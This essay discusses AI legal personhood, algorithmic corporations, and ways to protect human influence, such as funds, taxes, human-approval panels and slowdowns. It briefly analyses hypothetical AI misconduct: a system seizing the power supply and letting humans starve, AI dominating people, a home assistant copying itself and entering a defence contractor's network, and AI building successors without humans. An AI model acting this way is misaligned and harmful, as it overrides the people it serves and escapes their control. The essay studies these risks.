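Salib and Goldstein think this is possible even if AI systems become better at every job. They give the example of Alice, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour. She could do her own taxes in half an hour, but she would give up $500 in legal fees. Betty, an accountant, needs an hour but charges only $300, so Alice hires her. An AI system might similarly pay people to look after its computers so that it could use all its computing power for something more valuable.

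Betty's income in this example is not guaranteed. If Alice learned to do her taxes in 30 seconds, she would lose only $8.33 in earnings by doing them herself, so she would pay Betty at most $8.33 for an hour's work. Betty could earn $300 for that hour only if Alice's time became worth $36,000 an hour. People's wages would therefore depend on whether AI systems' time gained value as fast as the systems got better at human jobs.

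An AI system's incentive to employ people also depends on which resource it is short of. People don't need computer chips to live, so a system short of chips might pay them in food and energy. But if energy is scarce, every worker uses up some of what the system most needs. Salib and Goldstein accept that it would then have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark".

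Their argument is therefore most convincing for a period when AI systems are strong enough to resist people but still benefit from human work. Bales thinks this is also when AI systems would have a reason to dominate people for their labour. A bargain could be valuable during that period, but it would be unwise to rely on it for centuries.

### Which AI system would own the money?

If an AI system can copy itself, a court has to know which copy owes a debt. Arbel and colleagues imagine a home assistant that creates seventeen copies of itself and consults several other companies' systems to speed up an internet connection. Three months later the FBI visits the owner because some of the systems had connected through a defence contractor's network. By then some of the systems no longer exist, and nobody can tell which one made the decision.

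Arbel and colleagues distinguish thin identification, which connects an AI system's action to a responsible person, from thick identification, which picks out a lasting AI agent with its own goals so that the law can punish or reward the agent itself. They argue that the law needs both because owners can't watch everything their agents do. If an employee murdered someone, for instance, it would be odd to hold only the employer liable.

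Arbel and colleagues propose the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, which people would own and AI systems would run. It would hold its own money and computing power, and each of its official actions would need a secure digital certificate. A court could trace any certified action to the A-corp and its human owners. The AI managers could give other systems limited permissions, but they would have to choose those systems carefully, because one with different goals might waste the A-corp's resources. Badly run A-corps would go out of business. Arbel and colleagues expect the survivors to behave like single agents with steady goals, so a fine would deter them even if none of their AI systems cared about the law.

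The certificate is a good answer to thin identification. A system could still break the law without using the certificate, but then it couldn't spend the A-corp's money. The incentives are less convincing. A fine deters AI managers only if the money would have served their goals, and the managers have little to lose if the human owners can withdraw the money at any time. If the owners can't withdraw it, they don't control much. Competition would also favour A-corps that were good at gathering resources, whether or not people benefited. The law professor Lynn LoPucki has instead called for bans on algorithms running businesses, arguing that such businesses would be mostly useful for crime.

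### The case for human control

Hoel and Aguirre oppose AI personhood of any kind. They argue that a being deserves the same rights as a human only if it has a unified consciousness that lasts over time and can feel good or bad. They doubt that current AI systems are conscious, and argue that even if they were, a swarm of copies would have the wrong kind of consciousness. This argument counts against giving AI systems rights for their own sake, but it does not count against Salib and Goldstein's proposal, which would give contract rights even to a system with no experiences.

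Hoel (2026) writes in *Here on the threshold of an AI "rights monster"* that the purpose of rights is freedom from control. Companies have gained many rights over the centuries, including the right to spend money on influencing elections. AI systems that ran companies could use those rights even if the law did not recognise the systems as persons. The systems could also campaign for more rights, and people would sympathise with them more easily than with a company.

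Birhane, van Dijk and Pasquale (2024) argue in *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally* that corporate rights have already weakened workers, consumers and voters. They see a more immediate danger in robot rights, which could protect the companies behind the robots from legal responsibility.

Hoel and Aguirre want the law to keep AI systems under the control of natural persons. They would also require developers to register each system and make its decisions readable in court, so that nobody could use a machine to avoid liability.

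The claim that almost any right for AI would lead to human disempowerment is too strong, since foreign companies have long had contract rights without gaining the vote. But the growth of corporate rights makes the danger believable. Ehrett (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, expects that lawyers could build a case for AI personhood on the rights of corporations.

The disagreement with Salib and Goldstein is mainly about whether people can keep control. People have little need to bargain with AI systems if they can, and a law that requires human control won't restore it if they can't. Salib and Goldstein describe today's AI systems as too weak to compete seriously with people, so granting the rights now would give up some control for little extra safety. But they want lawmakers to start preparing, because the law changes slowly.

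### What lawmakers have forbidden

At least four US states explicitly prohibit AI personhood, according to Hoel and Aguirre. The article *Legal Personhood of Potential People* notes that Idaho passed the first such law in 2022. That law also denies personhood to animals, objects and parts of the natural environment. North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023. Utah's 2024 law has a longer list of exclusions, which includes land, plants and the weather.

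*Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) describes the Idaho and Utah laws as a backlash against campaigns to extend legal personhood to animals, nature and AI. The laws prevent courts and public agencies from recognising such personhood, but a later legislature could repeal them.

These laws might not stop a company like Delaware's AIC, because the legal person would be the company, not the AI system running it. States also generally let companies from other states do business within their borders. Bills introduced in Missouri and Ohio in 2025 went further and would have declared AI systems non-sentient and barred them from owning property, marrying or serving as company directors or managers. A bill filed in Oklahoma for the 2026 session would only have denied AI systems legal personhood.

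In 2017 the European Parliament suggested considering a status of "electronic persons" for some robots, partly to settle who should pay for the harm they caused. Hundreds of experts signed an open letter against the idea, as *Tool or Colleague?* recounts, and the European Commission did not take it up.

### Why holding office is different

The right to own property need not come with political rights. The Future of Life Institute calls the narrow legal status of companies and rivers "thin" personhood, as opposed to the "thick" personhood of human citizens, which includes the right to vote.

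Delaware already treats some positions differently from business. Since April 2026, its law has made clear that a nonhuman entity can't be licensed as a nurse or physician or use those titles, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. This is consistent with the state considering AI-run companies, because a customer can usually refuse to deal with a company, while a patient often has to trust whoever is on duty.

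People have even less choice about public officials, since nobody can decline a minister's decision. Salib and Goldstein's case for property rests on trades that benefit both sides, but a minister also has power over people who gain nothing and never agreed to it. Property rights wouldn't make an AI minister accountable either. A fine might deter a company that wants to keep its money, but it could hardly repay a country for years of bad tenders.

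An AI system can do useful work for a government without holding office. Albania could use Diella to examine every bid and still give a human minister the title and the legal responsibility for the result.

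## What could protect human interests once institutions no longer need people?

A law that keeps AI systems out of office wouldn't give people any influence over officials who no longer need them. Being needed has given people an income, helped make their votes count and let them refuse orders they thought wrong. Most proposals for protecting people would replace only one of these benefits, and they rely on someone to enforce them, usually a state that may also have stopped needing people.

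### A share of the capital

People who can't earn wages could own part of whatever earns the money. The Alaska Permanent Fund is the best-known attempt to do this for a whole population. After oil companies found a huge field at Prudhoe Bay in 1968, Alaskans amended their constitution in 1976 to put at least a quarter of the state's royalties and rents from oil and minerals into a fund. The constitution lets the state invest the principal but not spend it, and leaves the use of the investment income to ordinary law.

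Since 1982 the state has used part of that income to pay an equal dividend to residents, including children, who have lived there for a full calendar year. The first payment was $1,000. A statute set the formula for later ones, and governments followed it for more than thirty years. In 1999 the state asked voters whether it could spend some of the fund's earnings on public services, and more than 80% said no.

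Oil prices collapsed in 2014 and left the state with a budget deficit. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for the dividend, which cut it from roughly $2,050 to $1,022. A state senator sued, but the Alaska Supreme Court ruled in 2017 that the dividend formula did not bind the government. The legislature has to approve the money every year, and the governor can veto it. Mike Dunleavy was elected governor in 2018 after promising full dividends, but the legislature would not fund them. The 2025 dividend was $1,000, worth less than a third of the first one after inflation.

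The fund has done much better than the dividend. It holds more than $80 billion, or over $100,000 per resident, and the state can draw about 5% of that each year. Most of the draw now pays for public services, so residents get back some of what they lost in dividends. The constitution protected the fund's principal, but only a statute protected the dividend. Alaska also abolished its personal income tax in 1980, so it needs its residents' money less than most states do. Residents' votes have kept the dividend going, but its value has still fallen.

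A fund that replaced wages would have to be far larger. Paying 340 million Americans $20,000 a year each from a 5% draw would take

340 million × $20,000 ÷ 0.05 = $136 trillion,

which is most of the wealth that American households owned in 2025. If AI made the country ten times richer, less than a tenth of its wealth would be enough. That is a good reason to buy the fund's stake early, before AI companies' shares become much more expensive.

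A government could also give the shares directly to people, so that no governor could veto the income. In 1992, Russia gave nearly every citizen a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies. Many people needed cash and sold their vouchers cheaply, or put them into investment funds that collapsed, and a few businessmen ended up with the most valuable companies. A ban on selling the shares would prevent this, but the owners would then depend on courts and regulators to make the companies pay them.

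### Taxes on AI income

Kulveit and colleagues suggest progressive taxes on the revenue that AI generates. The government could share out some of the money and use the rest to subsidise human participation in important sectors.

Sharing out the money would replace lost wages, while subsidies for employing people are meant to keep them inside institutions, where they might notice a problem or object to it. Suppose a hospital can fill a post with a person for $60,000 a year or with an AI system for $10,000. A subsidy of $50,000 would make the cost equal, and subsidising a million such posts would cost the government $50 billion a year. If the AI system's price fell to $1,000, the government would have to spend $59 billion.

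A subsidised job like that one can give someone an income and let her see what the institution decides. But she would have little bargaining power, because the institution still wouldn't need her. If the hospital worker went on strike, the hospital could replace her for $10,000 and the government would save its subsidy.

### Shifting the burden

Kulveit and colleagues object that using one institution to repair another can shift the burden to the institution making the repair. If AI systems take people's jobs and the state pays everyone an income, people depend on the state instead of a misaligned economy. The state would then gain economic influence over people while they lose their own economic influence over it, because it no longer needs their taxes.

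The same problem arises outside the economy. A government that protects people from harmful AI-made culture also gains power over what they see and read. Giving citizens more direct control of the government would limit that power but would make the government more vulnerable to anything that manipulates their opinions.

This objection is much stronger against benefits that officials can grant or refuse than against an equal payment to everyone. If officials can stop one critic's income, few people will dare to criticise them. A governor of Alaska can't use the dividend this way, because everyone who qualifies gets the same amount. To punish his opponents, he would have to cut his supporters' payments too.

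Even an equal payment can be cut. Walker's veto reduced everyone's income at once, even though he still had to face voters. A government that had nothing to fear from voters, taxpayers or soldiers could stop the payment altogether. Separate funds with separately elected boards would make this harder, but they would all rely on the same courts and police to protect their assets.

### Decisions that only people may make

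Kulveit and colleagues also suggest laws that require human oversight of critical decisions and limit AI autonomy in certain fields. In an army or a court, such laws would be meant to preserve people's power to refuse. In a small precedent, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, although neither country can check whether the other is keeping to the agreement.

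The number of people who have to agree matters a good deal. Suppose an illegal order to an army of robots needs the approval of 20 officers, and each would refuse with a probability of 5%, independently of the others. The chance that nobody refuses is

0.95^20 ≈ 36%.

With 200 officers it falls to about 0.004%. In practice a ruler would choose loyal officers, so their decisions would not be independent.

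Juries are a good model for protecting people from institutions that no longer need them. Courts draw jurors from the public, and English judges have been unable to punish them for their verdicts since 1670. A country could require a randomly chosen panel of citizens to approve any use of armed robots against its own population. The panel would be far too slow for missile defence, but a government can usually wait an hour before clearing a public square.

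The panel would still need a way to enforce its refusal. The US Constitution forbids Congress to fund the army for more than two years at a time, so a president who wants to keep an army has to return to Congress regularly for money. This works partly because soldiers and suppliers expect to be paid. Robots don't need wages, so a modern version might make their operating codes expire unless the legislature renewed them. It would also have to stop the engineers who issue the codes from issuing them without the legislature's approval.

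Kulveit and colleagues expect people to evade rules like these, and to try harder as the forbidden uses of AI become more valuable. A country that keeps the rules may also fall behind one that doesn't. They conclude that limits on AI influence will mostly be stopgaps. That seems right for companies and for armies that might have to fight each other. It is less convincing for criminal trials and votes on legislation. A country gains little over its rivals by trying cases faster, so it would lose fairly little by keeping humans in charge of those decisions.

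### Would early promises hold?

Supporters of these protections can reply that people should secure them now, while governments still need people, and make them very hard to repeal. Governments might then be unable to use their new power over people. Some guarantees have held when a government tried to break them. The Illinois constitution of 1970 forbids the state to reduce its employees' pensions. The legislature cut them anyway in 2013, when the state was deep in debt, and in 2015 the state's supreme court unanimously struck down the cuts.

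The guarantee has also been expensive. Illinois has promised its employees roughly $140 billion more than it has set aside, and later taxpayers can't renegotiate the promise. Michigan's constitution has a similar clause, but after Detroit went bankrupt, a federal judge ruled in 2013 that bankruptcy law allowed pension cuts. Many retired city workers lost 4.5% of their pensions and their inflation increases.

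Those pensioners lived in states that still needed people. Promises are tested harder when the people they were made to lose their bargaining power. In 1868, after the Lakota and their allies had forced the US Army to abandon several forts, the United States signed the Treaty of Fort Laramie. It reserved the Black Hills for the Sioux, the group of nations that includes the Lakota, and barred any sale of the land unless three-quarters of the adult men signed. An army expedition reported gold there in 1874. Congress took the hills in 1877 with the signatures of about a tenth of the men.

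This is almost exactly the kind of promise the reply recommends. The Lakota obtained it while they were strong, and it was hard to amend, but it lasted nine years. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld an award of more than $100 million in compensation, which the Sioux have refused because they want the land back.

The Fifteenth Amendment to the US Constitution, ratified in 1870, barred states from denying anyone the vote because of race. Once the federal government stopped enforcing it, southern states excluded Black voters with literacy tests and poll taxes. In Louisiana, the number of registered Black voters fell from about 130,000 in 1896 to about 1,300 in 1904. But the amendment stayed in the Constitution, and Congress relied on it to pass the Voting Rights Act of 1965. By then a mass movement was demanding enforcement, and its members still had economic power. When Black residents of Montgomery,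 Alabama, boycotted the buses in 1955, the bus company lost most of its passengers.

Early guarantees are worth having mainly because they delay a betrayal and give people a legal claim to use later. They are much weaker when only the party that made the promise can enforce it. The most promising guarantees would keep a government partly dependent on people, instead of only telling it to act as if it were. For example, its robots could need codes that expire unless people renew them.

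### How would anyone know?

People need to see their influence shrinking before they can defend it. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital. They would also track the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, how much money AI systems spend without supervision, and how complex legislation has become.

AI's share of GDP could be misleading as a measure of how much institutions rely on AI. Suppose a law firm with $1 million in revenue spends $50,000, or 5%, on AI services. The price then falls by 90%, and the firm gives the AI system five times as much work. It now pays $25,000, so AI's measured share has halved even though the firm relies on it far more.

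Corporate decisions are also hard to count, because a director may sign whatever the software proposes. Knowing how often directors reject proposals would help, though a low rate could also mean the proposals are good. Unsupervised spending may be the easiest measure to collect, since banks could record which payments a person approved.

None of these metrics would replace the influence that people lose, but a law could use them to replace some of it, for instance by raising the dividend whenever unsupervised AI spending passed a certain level. Kulveit and colleagues list the location of the dangerous thresholds as an open question, however. A government could also tamper with the figures, as Argentina's did with its inflation statistics from 2007, so statisticians outside the government would need access to the underlying data.

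### Can people deal with the problem as it appears?

Davidson's suggestion to leave most of the work until the problem starts to appear has some merit here, because early laws can easily target the wrong thing. A tax on tokens might raise nothing if later AI systems stopped using them, and a constitutional rule that turned out badly could be as hard to remove as the Illinois pension clause.

Waiting also assumes that people will act once the evidence is clear. Governments have had good evidence of climate change for decades, and their response is still too weak. Alaska acted fairly quickly, but it needed eight years after the discovery of oil at Prudhoe Bay to set up the fund and another six to pay a dividend. Unlike the oil, an AI company can move to another state during such a delay.

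Decisions about tax rates and payments can reasonably wait, because a legislature can change both every year. Waiting to protect the legislature's power to make those changes is much riskier, because people may later have too little bargaining power to secure that protection.

### Buying time

Slowing AI development would give people longer to set up these protections. It would also preserve some of institutions' existing need for people, which the other proposals mostly can't do. But the effect would be limited. In *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, Rodriguez points out that businesses could keep finding new uses for existing models even if nobody built more powerful ones. They could therefore keep replacing workers.

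In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, to ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. They want governments to be able to choose a slowdown, because competition makes it hard for any company or country to slow down alone, but they don't ask for one now.

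OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, an essay that gives its author's own views, applies similar reasoning to companies in general, whose owners may have to leave management to AI systems to compete. The letter's tools might address competition between AI developers, but they would not stop a supermarket from automating its management to keep up with a rival.

The White House accord of September 2026 goes further in one respect, because it commits companies to acting now. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement by six companies on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The signatories met officials on 3 December and agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They also agreed to have minimum standards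 for their internal controls by 31 January 2027.

These controls are meant to stop models from, for example, entering computer systems unexpectedly. They could help companies control their models, but they would not give outsiders more influence over how the companies use AI. The companies hire the auditors, and their own boards review their compliance. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make the framework binding.

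Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department sets safety rules. The ban would cover systems able to plan and carry out the "destruction or disempowerment of humanity", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* adds that a court could dissolve a company that did so.

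Of the three initiatives, the bill would do the most to keep people necessary, because it would forbid systems that outperform people at most kinds of thinking. But its wording on disempowerment covers only what a single system can do, so thousands of weaker systems could each take over one ordinary task without any of them being banned. The new department would at least answer to elected politicians, making it a more independent enforcer than a company's own board.

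The bill has little chance of passing soon. It was still in committee when Tom's Guide described it in the autumn in *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, and it will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before its term ends on 3 January 2027.

Anthropic was one of two leading AI companies that made their own proposals in November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable" but wants a law to slow development. His proposals include a waiting period of 60 to 90 days to keep AI systems from building their own successors without human involvement, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day trial version and delayed training its next leading model by at least six weeks.

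Over five generations of models, the legal waiting period would add 10 to 15 months, and Anthropic's own version would add 70 days. These delays might be long enough to fix a security problem, but they are very short compared with the fourteen years Alaska took to turn an oil discovery into a dividend.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that many years are needed, mainly to learn how to align superintelligent AI. Since the US lead over China is much shorter, he wants the United States to pause as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. His timescale is also more realistic for changing constitutions and building up public funds, but it depends on an agreement that nobody has yet reached.

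In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, OpenAI argues for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, not only how fast AI improves. According to Business Today's *ChatGPT turns 4*, the limits would evolve over time, and OpenAI's reason is that systems vastly more intelligent than people would be very hard to control. Such limits could help people keep control of AI systems, but they would not make institutions need people, because an AI system no more capable than an accountant could still replace the accountant if it cost a hundredth as much.
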